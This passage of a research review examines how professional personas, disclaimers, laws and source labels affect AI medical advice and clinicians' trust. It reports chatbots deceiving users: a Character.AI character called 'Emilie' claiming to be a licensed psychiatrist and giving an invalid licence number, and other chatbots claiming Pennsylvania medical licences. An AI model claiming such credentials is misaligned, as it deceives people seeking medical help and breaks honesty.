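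The gains may have little to do with better medical judgement. The medical personas made models send more patients to emergency care overall, by up to 21 percentage points in one model. Suppose that a persona moves 20 of every 100 patients into the emergency category regardless of how ill they are. If 90% of those moved need emergency care, 18 of the changes correct an error and 2 introduce one. If only 10% need it, 2 of the changes correct an error and 18 send people to an emergency department unnecessarily. A persona that only made the model recommend emergency care more often would therefore improve accuracy among patients with suspected strokes and reduce it among patients with sore throats.

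Instructions about manner were no more dependable. When Abdullahi and colleagues made the physician persona "cautious", the largest HuatuoGPT model advised emergency care for 72% of patients, compared with 69% when the persona was "bold". MedGemma advised it less often as the cautious physician (85%) than as the bold one (87%). Developers therefore can't assume that writing "cautious" into a persona will make the advice more cautious.

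The researchers also gave the models 466 questions from patients, written to elicit unsafe advice, and had three language models rank the replies. Replies given under medical personas generally ranked higher, though two of the three judges were HuatuoGPT models ranking their own output. But on questions about practising medicine without a licence, the judges ranked the 70-billion-parameter model's replies as safer and more helpful when it had no persona than when it had a physician persona.

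Three clinicians then compared pairs of replies without knowing which persona had produced them. On the patient-safety questions, they preferred the medical persona's reply 77.5% of the time when they were at least 50% confident. This is one of the few findings here that comes from clinicians, but it concerns the quality of the replies, since none of the three saw a claimed identity. It is also fragile, because all three were co-authors of the paper and their agreement with one another was measured on 16 replies. The researchers had picked equal numbers of cases in which the AI judges favoured medical and non-medical personas, so the clinicians probably disagreed with those judges fairly often. When asked about the reasoning behind the triage decisions, the clinicians had low confidence in 95.9% of their responses.

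None of the personas was a family doctor or a pharmacist, so a persona suited to the setting might avoid the losses. For now, a physician who reads "As your clinical pharmacist" has no reason to expect the model to recommend a better dose than it would without the title.

### The decline of disclaimers

Chatbots once warned in many medical answers that they were not doctors. *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) checked for such warnings in the output of models from 2022 to 2025. It used 500 medical questions, 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin. Language models included a disclaimer in 26.3% of outputs in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. Among models that interpret images, the rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

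A medical disclaimer is different from the disclosure that Diep measured. A human columnist might write "this is not medical advice", and an assistant can mention its training data without giving any warning. A model could therefore have stopped giving disclaimers while remaining open about being an AI.

The decline probably matters more to patients than to clinicians. A physician gains nothing from a reminder to consult a physician, and a sentence that appears under good and bad answers alike can't help her tell them apart. A warning specific to the answer would help her more, for example that the assistant found no trial in patients with kidney failure. Diep cites the decline as a change in what models produce and distinguishes it from any change in what users believe.

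### Developers' rules for their own models

The large developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models allows a business that builds on Claude to give it another name and personality. But Claude should not deceive users into thinking they are talking with a human, and it should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks whether they are, even if the business wants it to. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, likewise allowed role-play and by default prohibited misleading users.

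Neither document makes an exception for professional users, so in principle both protect physicians as well as patients. But a rule about sincere questions helps only people who ask them. The physician with the dosing question has no reason to ask whether she is talking to an AI, because she opened an AI assistant. She may still wrongly believe that a pharmacist wrote or checked the reply.

Publishing a rule also doesn't ensure that models follow it. OpenAI's two open-weight models had some of the higher disclosure rates in Diep's audit, at 70.4% and 64.6% of answers under professional personas, but about a third of their answers still contained no disclosure. Diep's questions never asked outright whether the speaker was an AI, so these omissions don't prove that the models would have denied being one. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also give it any instructions they choose.

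### Laws about identity and laws about titles

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people, including clinicians, so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which this duty applies. The duty does not apply when the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. This exception will often cover a tool that a hospital has introduced to its doctors as an AI. Telling those doctors again that the tool is an AI would not correct a false impression that a pharmacist had reviewed its answer.

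The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which the governor approved on 11 October 2025, extends the state's existing restrictions on professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. The restrictions apply to a product's advertising and to the way it functions. The act also prohibits any term or phrase implying that a licensed human is providing the AI's advice, reports or assessments. Each use of a prohibited term or phrase is a separate violation, and the licensing board for the profession concerned can seek an injunction.

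According to the California Board of Psychology's *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence*, the act took effect on 1 January 2026 and is meant to protect consumers. The act's text does not specify an audience. California licenses pharmacists under the same division of its code, so an assistant that tells a hospital doctor "As your clinical pharmacist" would probably breach the act, even if no patient saw the words. A company might reply that no doctor could take the phrase literally when the product is plainly an AI. That defence is harder to make because the act covers phrases that merely imply a licensed human, but a board or a court would have to decide.

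An earlier California law is much narrower. It applies when a clinic or hospital uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The law does not cover answers that go only to a physician.

AB 489 doesn't require an assistant to say anything about itself. A developer can comply by deleting the word "pharmacist" while leaving the confident tone and citations unchanged. That would remove one misleading reason to trust the assistant, but it wouldn't help the physician judge whether the dose is right.

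### Pennsylvania and a psychiatrist called Emilie

Pennsylvania is testing whether older law covers such claims. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, accuses Character Technologies of practising medicine without a licence. The company runs Character.AI, where users create characters that other users can talk to. The account below is the state's, and no court has yet tested it.

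A state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April. The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". The character claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and registration in the United Kingdom. When asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave an invalid medical licence number.

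The state's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to "hold forth" as authorised to practise, including by using a title. The board can ask a court for an injunction without showing that anyone was harmed, so it doesn't have to prove that any user believed Emilie.

Character Technologies declined to discuss the case, but a spokesperson told Engadget, in *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*, that the characters are fictional and created by users. The spokesperson added that every chat carries prominent disclaimers that a character is not a real person and that users should not rely on it for professional advice.

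Two disputes seem likely to decide the matter. The first is over who presented Emilie as a doctor. If a user wrote her description, the company can argue that the user made the claim, although a description of that length contains no licence number, and the character gave one only when the investigator asked. The second is over whether a general notice that everything is fiction cancels a specific claim made in the conversation. The company's case is strongest for users who came to play a game and weaker for someone who describes symptoms of depression and asks whether the doctor is licensed in his state, because people ask such questions to check whether something is real.

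When Pennsylvania's Shapiro Administration announced the suit, it said that it was seeking a preliminary injunction. The case was still pending on 18 August, according to *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026). The suit does not seem to have deterred other companies. *Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) reported in June that chatbots on five websites claimed to hold Pennsylvania medical licences when journalists prompted them.

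All of this concerns members of the public, and so do outright bans on AI therapy chatbots. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists such bans in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. However, the passages of the Medical Practice Act that Pennsylvania relies on don't depend on who hears the claim, so a ruling against Character Technologies could also worry a company whose assistant tells doctors it is a doctor.

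### Can the clinician review the basis of the advice?

For clinicians' tools, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead asks whether software counts as a medical device and so comes under its oversight. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets an exemption that Congress created in 2016. This guidance, dated 29 January, replaced a version issued three weeks earlier.

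To qualify, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as facts about the patient, published studies or guidelines. Its recommendations must be for health professionals, not patients. And it must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

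The last condition meets the needs of the physician with the dosing question better than any rule about titles. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The physician could then see, for instance, whether the developer had validated the assistant only in patients with healthy kidneys.

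But independent review is a condition for exemption from device regulation, and developers who can't meet it may still sell their product as a regulated device. The guidance isn't binding, so a company can take another approach if it satisfies the underlying statute. None of the four conditions concerns what the software calls itself, so an assistant could meet all of them and still open with "As your clinical pharmacist", at least outside California.

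Whether software meets the conditions also depends on its intended use. A developer can supply two papers and a clear account of the software's validation, but a physician with one minute to decide may not read them. According to the National Law Review, the FDA's new guidance says the agency will consider how time-critical the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a professional can really review the basis of a recommendation. A company that sells an assistant for use in cardiac arrests may therefore find this condition hard to meet. A dosing question on an ordinary ward is less obviously urgent, even if the physician has no more time to check the answer.

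## Do clinicians treat the same advice differently when its stated source changes?

A physician who has no time to check a recommended dose usually still has some idea where it came from. Researchers can test whether that idea affects her decision by giving clinicians the same advice but telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. They assign these labels at random, so a reliable difference between the groups must come from the label.

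Researchers need to record both how clinicians rate the advice and what they decide. Some of the advice should also be incorrect. A label that made clinicians more willing to accept any suggestion would raise their accuracy when the advice was correct and lower it when the advice was incorrect, so researchers who tested only correct advice could mistake credulity for good judgement.

Usually each clinician sees a single label throughout. Someone who saw both might adjust her ratings to fit her general opinion of AI.

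### Dr Johnson and CHEST-AI

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine from the US and Canada. Each participant read eight chest X-rays online, each with a short patient history and advice consisting of a list of findings and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the instructions attributed it either to CHEST-AI, a "well-trained, deep-learning-based" model, or to Dr S. Johnson, "an experienced radiologist". Both were described as having a performance record "on par with experts in the field", which participants could not check. For two of the eight X-rays, the advice was plausible but wrong.

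Participants used seven-point scales to rate how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. Radiologists' combined ratings were about half a point higher when the advice seemed to come from Dr Johnson. Among the other physicians, the gap was about a fifth of a point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.165).

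The study is weak evidence that radiologists and the other physicians responded differently to the label, because the two gaps, 0.53 and 0.22, differ by only about 1.4 standard errors. The groups differed much more clearly in how they responded to errors. Wrong advice lowered radiologists' ratings by one point and the other physicians' by 0.4.

The label had no detectable effect on diagnoses in either group, but the quality of the advice had a very large effect. Radiologists performed about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Among radiologists, 27.5% followed both of the wrong suggestions they saw and 28.3% rejected both. Among the other physicians, 41.7% followed both and 17.3% rejected both. These figures imply that radiologists followed about half of the wrong advice and the other physicians about 62%.

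Gaube and colleagues call physicians "susceptible" if they followed all the wrong advice they received. That label may be too strong, because each physician received only two wrong suggestions. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of following each wrong suggestion, a quarter would follow both and a quarter would reject both, which is close to what happened. The study therefore can't show that some radiologists are much more gullible than others.

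The accuracy score counted participants as correct when they rejected wrong advice, whatever diagnosis they gave instead. It therefore measures whether physicians agreed with right advice and disagreed with wrong advice, which is closer to reliance than to diagnostic skill. It can't be used to calculate RAIR or RSR, because no participant gave an answer before seeing the advice.

The study also does not rule out a modest effect of the label on reliance. The radiologists made 276 decisions about wrong advice, about 138 under each label. If they followed that advice 10 percentage points more often under one label than the other, an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect the difference.

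Still, radiologists rated advice labeled as AI clearly lower and did not follow it detectably less. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to change a diagnosis, or that the ratings may not have reflected what participants thought. The order may also have mattered, because physicians normally ask a colleague's opinion after looking at a case themselves, but here the suggested diagnosis came with the X-ray. Someone who has just read "broken rib" will probably look for a broken rib, whoever suggested it. Participants were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, so some who followed bad advice seem to have doubted it.

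### The same X-rays with only correct advice

The researchers repeated the experiment about two years later with 117 internal or emergency physicians and 106 radiologists, and reported the results in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). The labels had the same wording, but all the advice was correct. Half of each participant's cases also had arrows marking the part of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis.

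This time the AI label did not significantly lower ratings. Radiologists rated advice labeled "AI" 0.02 points higher than advice labeled "human", and the other physicians rated it 0.04 points lower. According to the paper's abstract, physicians rated AI advice higher, but in the results section the difference is not significant for either group or for the two combined.

Physicians were slightly more accurate with the AI label, by 3.15% among radiologists and 4.22% among the others, but neither difference was significant. In a model that combined the two groups, the AI label was associated with higher accuracy (p = 0.007). That estimate is for X-rays without arrows, where the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 2.1 times as high with the AI label. For X-rays with arrows, the model implies that the odds were about 1.2 times as high.

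Because every suggestion was correct, participants could score 100% by agreeing with everything. A higher score under the AI label means that physicians agreed more with advice carrying that label, but the experiment didn't test whether they would also have agreed more with incorrect advice. Similarly, the arrows improved the internal and emergency physicians' scores by 5.66%, but an arrow pointing at the wrong spot might have been just as persuasive.

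Radiologists were also more confident in their diagnoses when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI, by 0.32 points on the seven-point scale, but they were not significantly more accurate. The researchers suggest that radiologists may assume an AI reads X-rays differently from a human, and so treat its agreement as stronger confirmation. That would be sensible if the AI made different mistakes from theirs, but radiologists couldn't know that from the label alone.

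Radiologists rated the AI's advice lower than the human's in 2021 but not in the later experiment. To find out why, the researchers compared ratings of correct advice without arrows, which both experiments included. Advice from Dr Johnson averaged 5.28 in the first experiment and 5.26 in the second. Advice from CHEST-AI averaged 4.96 in the first, where it sometimes made mistakes, and 5.28 in the second, where it made none. Gaube and colleagues take this as a sign that people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a human's.

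If so, the AI label's effect on trust varies, and clinicians may start with much the same view of both advisers, then lose more trust in the AI when they notice errors. But the researchers didn't randomly assign physicians to the two experiments. They found no differences in attitudes to or knowledge of AI that could explain the change, though other differences between the samples could. The second experiment also fell short of its planned 128 participants in each group. To settle this, researchers would have to vary both the label and the adviser's error rate in one experiment.

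### A dipstick and an AI tool with the same accuracy

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) compared an AI with a familiar test rather than with a colleague in *AI adoption by human experts*, a July 2026 working paper that has not been peer-reviewed. They studied 372 primary care physicians from 21.5% of Denmark's primary care clinics. These clinics closely resembled the rest in size, patients and prescribing.

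Physicians each read six invented cases of a suspected urinary tract infection. For each case, they estimated the probability of a bacterial infection, decided whether to prescribe an antibiotic, received one new result, and then made both judgments again. Some physicians received a urine dipstick reading for white blood cells, while others received a prediction of the laboratory culture result from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's records. The researchers asked physicians to assume that the tool was clinically approved.

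Each result was either positive or negative. Physicians in both groups read that the result had a sensitivity of 80% (positive for 80% of infected patients) and a specificity of 60% (negative for 60% of uninfected patients).

Suppose a physician sees 100 such patients, 50 of whom are infected. The test will be positive for 40 of the infected patients and 20 of the others, so a positive result should raise her estimate of infection from 50% to 40 in 60, or 67%. It will be negative for 10 infected patients and 30 uninfected ones, so a negative result should lower her estimate to 10 in 40, or 25%. Negative results should change her estimate more than positive ones because this test is better at ruling out an infection than at confirming it. In the terms used earlier for signs of authority, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 1/3.

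The physicians who saw a dipstick result changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points. Those who saw an AI result changed theirs by 7.6 points (41%) less.

Huang and colleagues also estimated the weight *w* that physicians gave each result, where a weight of 1 is exactly what Bayes' rule requires. For a physician who starts at 50%, the odds of infection after the result are

$$\text{odds after the result}=(\text{likelihood ratio})^{w}$$

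The average weights for the dipstick were 1.07 after a positive result and 1.12 after a negative one. For the AI, they were 0.87 and 0.55. The table applies these weights to the example.

| Estimated chance of infection, starting from 50% | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Physicians who saw a dipstick result | 68% | 23% |
| Physicians who saw an AI result | 65% | 35% |

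Physicians came close to the right answer after both positive and negative dipstick results, but they shifted their estimates by about 15 points after either AI result, as if positive and negative results were equally informative.

These averages include the 34.1% of physicians who largely ignored the AI, changing their estimates by less than three points in at least four of the six cases. Only 6.7% ignored the dipstick in this way. The physicians who used the AI gave its positive results as much weight as physicians gave a positive dipstick, but they still gave its negative results too little weight.

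The researchers explain the second problem convincingly. Doctors learn in training that a negative reading for white blood cells helps rule out an infection, so they don't have to work out the probabilities each time. They had no such rule for the AI, and the two percentages in the instructions were evidently not enough to make up for that.

Some of the 41% might be reasonable. The AI tool drew on the patient's records, and the physician had already used some of the same information, such as other illnesses and current prescriptions, to make her first estimate. If the AI's result partly repeated what she knew, she should have changed her estimate less than she would after a new urine test. But a later part of the experiment suggests that physicians weren't good at spotting repeated information, which weakens this explanation. It also fits poorly with physicians' comments. Those who mentioned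 that the tool used more data than they had were more likely to use its results, while those who ignored the tool tended to express general distrust or object that they couldn't see how it worked.

A belief that the AI was less accurate explains little of the label's effect. Before the experiment, physicians estimated the dipstick's sensitivity at 76% and its specificity at 50% on average, so the stated figures made the AI look slightly better than the dipstick. The label's effect was almost the same among physicians who had underestimated the dipstick. Physicians also responded more strongly to positive AI results when the researchers stated a higher accuracy, so they weren't completely ignoring the numbers.

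The physicians who ignored the AI were similar to the others in age, sex, familiarity with generative AI and quality of prescribing. They were more likely to work in clinics that relied on telephone consultations and less likely to work in clinics that used email and video heavily. Nobody mentioned legal liability, which may be because malpractice suits are very rare in Denmark. American physicians might well have raised it.

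### From beliefs to antibiotics

The label affected prescribing less consistently than it affected beliefs. Physicians prescribed antibiotics at statistically similar rates after a positive result from the AI or the dipstick. They prescribed 31% more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick result, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). They were also 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick result (p = 0.037).

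So distrust of the AI led to more treatment here, because its negative results often failed to reassure physicians. It is impossible to tell whether the extra prescriptions were mistakes, because the patients were invented and the researchers did not decide which of them had an infection.

In a later part of the experiment, physicians saw three more cases with both an AI result and a dipstick result, which always agreed. The researchers told some physicians that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account and others that it hadn't. This should have changed the physicians' estimates considerably. Suppose a physician starts with an estimate of 20% and both results are positive, with likelihood ratios of 2 for the AI and 1.4 for the dipstick. If the AI didn't use the dipstick result, both results count and her estimate should rise to 41%. If the AI had already made full use of it, only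 the AI's result counts and her estimate should rise to 33%.

Physicians changed their estimates by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the AI had used the dipstick result, even though a reminder appeared on every screen when it had. By Bayes' rule, the average change should have been 7.3 percentage points smaller when the AI had used the result. Economists call this error correlation neglect, and Goldman warns against it in his analysis of agreement.

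The error seems to have affected treatment as well. When a redundant positive dipstick accompanied a positive AI result, physicians prescribed almost twice as often as after an equally accurate AI result alone. The cases with two results always came later in the survey, so the order might explain some of the increase. More than three quarters of physicians said it was important to see the dipstick separately, but fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it better than the AI.

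Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists also made both kinds of error: they gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. The experiment varied whether radiologists received a prediction, so it doesn't show what the AI label contributed. The physician with the dosing question could make the second error. If her assistant had already used the patient's latest kidney test to choose a dose, she might look up that test, see that it fits the dose, and feel more reassured than she should.

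### Experiments with other labels

Spatscheck, Airich and Wirsing (2026), in *Why Clinicians Still Trust Humans Over (Gen)AI Systems*, attributed identical diagnostic advice to a human expert, an AI that follows fixed rules or a generative AI. Clinicians rated the advice as more trustworthy and competent when it seemed to come from a human, and they treated the two kinds of AI much alike. Stating the adviser's confidence in each case made no difference to trust, perceived competence or willingness to use the advice. These results are preliminary and concern ratings and intentions, where the 2021 X-ray study also found an effect. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, lay people also modestly preferred advice attributed to a nurse, but they seemed to care more about whether the advice was intuitive.

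A label can also affect how clinicians judge one another. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues had 276 practising clinicians read about a physician. The clinicians rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7 when the description mentioned no AI and at 3.79 when the physician used generative AI as the main tool for decisions. The rating fell less when the AI was described as a way of checking decisions. The clinicians were rating the physician who used the AI, so the results don't show that they thought its advice was worse. But the risk to her reputation gives a clinician a reason to sound sceptical of AI when a researcher asks, even if she follows its advice in private.

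*Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis*, a registered field experiment, varies the stated source of a diagnosis that the patient brings to the appointment. The plan is for at least 288 physicians to see patient profiles that mention a diagnosis from an AI, one from a friend of a friend, or neither.

### Why the label matters in some experiments and not in others

| Experiment | What the AI was compared with | Effect of the AI label on ratings or beliefs | Effect of the AI label on decisions |
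|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | A radiologist | Radiologists' ratings about half a point lower | None detected |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2023 | A radiologist | None on ratings; radiologists more confident | Slightly more agreement with correct advice in the combined model |
| Huang and colleagues | A dipstick test | Estimates changed 41% less | Fewer planned prescriptions dropped after a negative result |
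| Spatscheck and colleagues | A human expert | Lower trust and perceived competence | Stated intentions only |

The choice of comparator probably explains much of the difference. CHEST-AI and Dr Johnson were both unfamiliar to the physicians and had the same claimed record. The Danish physicians compared a new tool with a test they already knew how to interpret, so they may have been reacting to its novelty as much as to the word "AI". A third group, given the same result from an unfamiliar laboratory test, could have helped separate these explanations. If physicians had discounted that test just as heavily, the AI label would have had little effect.

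The tasks also differed in how much physicians could check. A radiologist who reads that a patient has a collapsed lung can look for it on the X-ray, so the source matters less. The Danish physicians received only the word "positive" or "negative" and had little to go on besides the source and its stated accuracy. The dosing question falls between the two because the physician can open the cited papers, but if she doesn't, her situation is closer to that of the Danish physicians.

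There is only weak evidence that specialists mark down AI advice more than other physicians do. Only the 2021 experiment found that specialists marked it down, and even there the difference between specialists and other physicians was uncertain. The 2023 experiment found no markdown in either group. The Danish study included only primary care physicians, so it can't compare specialists with generalists.

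Whether a study detects an effect of the label depends heavily on how it measures the outcome. In the Danish study, physicians gave a probability from 0 to 100%, which can register a small loss of trust. The X-ray studies could miss such a loss because they scored diagnoses by whether physicians agreed with the suggestion. A radiologist who is 85% sure of a diagnosis when it comes from Dr Johnson and 75% sure when it comes from CHEST-AI will accept it both times. Prescribing is also a yes-or-no decision, and the Danish study found a label effect on it only after negative results. The evidence so far suggests that an AI label can lower clinicians' trust somewhat but changes their decisions mainly in close cases.

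### No AI in these experiments claimed to be a colleague

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the label, which contrasted an AI with a human, a test or no AI at all. No system described itself or claimed a profession, so the experiments can't show how clinicians respond when an assistant they know is an AI writes "As your clinical pharmacist".

Even if clinicians prefer human advice, they may not trust an AI more because it has a human title. The physicians who saw Dr Johnson's name had good reason to think that a person had read the X-ray. The physician with the dosing question opened an AI assistant, so the title may not change her belief about who is answering. It could make the answer seem more expert, make her suspicious or have no effect.

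To find out, researchers would have to give every clinician the same answers from an openly identified AI and vary only whether it calls itself a pharmacist. Some of those answers would have to give wrong doses, and the clinicians would have to rate the advice and decide what to prescribe.

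## Does an AI that presents itself as a doctor or a peer gain more trust?

Most experiments that give a medical chatbot a title, role or personality have used lay people, as have all those described below. They can show whether a title affects lay people's trust in an adviser they know to be an AI, but not how it affects the trust of a physician who knows some pharmacology and has to sign the prescription.

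The studies also differ in how much they changed about the chatbot. Some changed a single word in its name, while others changed its name, picture, vocabulary and sense of humour together.

### A title and nothing else

Of these experiments, the one in *The Effects of a Health Care Chatbot's Complexity and Persona* (Biro, Linder and Neyens, 2023) best isolates the effect of the chatbot's title. In it, 71 students at Clemson University had up to 15 minutes to learn about blood pressure from a chatbot called "Dr Sarah", "Nurse Sarah" or "Nursing Student Sarah". A researcher in another room secretly sent the replies, using the same prepared list for all three.

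The doctor's title had no detectable effect on trust, but the study had little chance of finding one because the researchers reduced trust to a yes or no, and only 9 of the 71 students said no. The odds of trusting Dr Sarah were 0.86 times the odds of trusting Nurse Sarah. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 4.95, so the doctor's title might have cut the odds to a seventh or multiplied them by almost five.

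Students found the chatbot harder to use when it presented itself as a nursing student than as a nurse (p = 0.02), a difference of about 0.4 points where the average rating was 6.0. They also rated the doctor somewhat below the nurse, though not significantly, so the ratings didn't follow professional rank. The chatbot's language mattered more for learning. Students who saw technical wording had 2.7 times the odds of being among those who learned most, but the wording did not change trust.

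*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* is a much larger test, with 1,502 US adults. Each participant read advice from a licensed nurse replying through a patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, which the instructions described as not built for clinical use. Both AI sources were openly AI but only one had a professional title, so comparing them comes closest of the group to the physician's situation.

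| Stated source | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Should the patient take it? (1 to 4) | Competence of the source (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 |
| "AI nurse" | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 |

Participants rated the AI nurse no more credible than ChatGPT. The published standard errors put the difference (AI nurse minus ChatGPT) between about −0.22 and +0.06, so any advantage for the AI nurse was probably below a tenth of a point. But ChatGPT is a familiar name and the AI nurse was new to everyone, so the title may have added about as much trust as ChatGPT's reputation did. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give one unfamiliar assistant a title for some participants and not for others.

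The title may have made the AI seem more competent to people who were sceptical of medicine. Greater scepticism was associated with higher competence ratings for the AI nurse (a correlation of 0.18) but was unrelated to those for ChatGPT. The result was exploratory, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ratings.

The researchers also varied whether the advice fitted common expectations. Some participants read the intuitive advice that cutting saturated fat lowers cholesterol, while others read that full-fat dairy is fine if the patient cuts carbohydrates. Participants rated the intuitive advice 0.34 points more credible. Intuitiveness and source affected credibility equally, each with a partial eta squared of 0.03 (roughly 3% of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained). Intuitiveness had a larger effect than source on ratings of whether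 the patient should take the advice (0.05 against 0.01).

All of the advice was accurate, so participants were marking down good advice because it surprised them. They did this more when the patient had chest discomfort than when the question was about diet. There was no sign that they did it less when the advice was attributed to a human nurse rather than an AI. Clinicians' expectations are better informed than lay people's, but they too may trust an assistant mostly when it agrees with them.

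### Roles that come with a personality

Nißen, Rüegger and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Health Care Chatbot Personas With Different Social Roles*, built four versions of a health chatbot, ordered from socially distant to close: an institution, an expert, a peer and the user's own inner voice. They created these roles with 13 cues, including the avatar, jargon, emojis and jokes. They randomly assigned 202 lay participants to one version and let another 49 choose one.

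Role had no overall effect on how attached people felt to the chatbot or whether they intended to use it (p = 0.87), contrary to the hypothesis that the closer roles would do better. Opposite preferences among younger and older participants seem to have cancelled out. Participants under 40 gave higher scores to the expert and the institution, while older participants gave higher scores to the peer and the inner voice (p = 0.01, partial eta squared 0.10). The study had about 50 people per role, so the age difference needs to be replicated before anyone designs a chatbot around it.

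People who chose the peer reported a stronger bond with it than people who were assigned it (5.28 against 4.54). The paper presents this as a benefit of free choice, but it could equally mean that people who already liked chatty chatbots chose the peer. Feeling attached to a chatbot also differs from trusting its advice on a dose, and nobody in this study had to decide whether to follow any advice.

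A doctor persona did better in a study of breast cancer screening. *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design* (Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues, 2026) showed Black women aged 40 to 74 an animation of a chatbot's opening messages. The chatbot was presented as "Ebony", a Black woman who was either a primary care doctor or a breast cancer survivor, and either polite or direct. A control version had no name, picture or first-person language.

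Compared with the control, the polite doctor had the highest ratings for both trust and intention to use the chatbot, contrary to the prediction that the direct style would do best. Some women liked seeing a Black woman represented, but others found the persona stereotyped or patronising. The control differed from the polite doctor in many ways, so its lower ratings can't be attributed to the missing title. The women were also judging a tool for booking a mammogram, and someone might let a chatbot do that without trusting it to choose a treatment.

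### When people think a human wrote the advice

A claim of human involvement affects lay people when they believe it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 members of the public. Participants all read the same four replies to medical questions, on subjects such as acid reflux and giving up smoking, but were told that the replies came from a human physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI.

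In the first experiment, participants rated the physician's advice as more reliable than the AI's by 0.28 standard deviations and more empathic by 0.27. The reliability gap is modest, since the average person in the physician group gave a higher rating than about 61% of the AI group. In the second experiment, participants were also less willing to follow advice that involved an AI, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

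Participants in the first experiment rated joint advice from an AI and a physician no higher than advice from the AI alone. Degachi and colleagues cite a similar result from Luce Lupetti and colleagues (2023), in which users were less likely to call an agent competent when it referred to professionals at a local hospital. An assistant that mentions the pharmacists behind it may therefore gain less trust than its developer hopes, at least with the public.

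Reis and colleagues recorded only one behaviour, whether participants saved a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the replies, and it did not follow the ratings. When the source was a physician, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% when it was an AI and 22.9% when it was both. Neither of the other figures differed significantly from the physician's. Saving a link is a much smaller commitment than taking medical advice, so this result is weak evidence of reliance. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, physicians' decisions similarly did not follow their ratings.

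Reis and colleagues changed who people believed had written the advice, whereas a title on an openly identified AI usually doesn't change that belief. This difference probably explains why the "human physician" label increased trust in their study and the "AI nurse" label did not in the other.

### Confidence, warmth and voice

An assistant can sound like an expert without claiming a title. Metzger and colleagues (2024) tested how a conversational agent's style and warnings about its limitations affected people's trust in it. According to Degachi and colleagues' summary, an authoritative style raised trust, but the warnings did not change it.

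People had some reason to ignore the warning, because a general notice, like the medical disclaimers described earlier, doesn't help them judge a particular answer. An authoritative style doesn't help either when a developer has set it for every answer, yet people did respond to it. Tone would be worth responding to if it matched the agent's actual confidence, which is why Degachi and colleagues treat assertiveness as a possible way to calibrate trust.

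*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) shows what can happen when an AI's tone doesn't match its accuracy. People answered trivia questions with the help of an AI called Marvin. They saw only the beginning of its reply, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on it. In one version, confident phrases always came with correct answers and hesitant ones with incorrect answers. In another, five of the first 20 replies were overconfident, and the remaining 30 were calibrated. Participants in the overconfident version scored lower, even in the calibrated rounds. Perhaps they had learned to distrust confident phrases and kept doing so after the phrases became informative. They could learn only because they got feedback, which a physician with a dosing question may never get.

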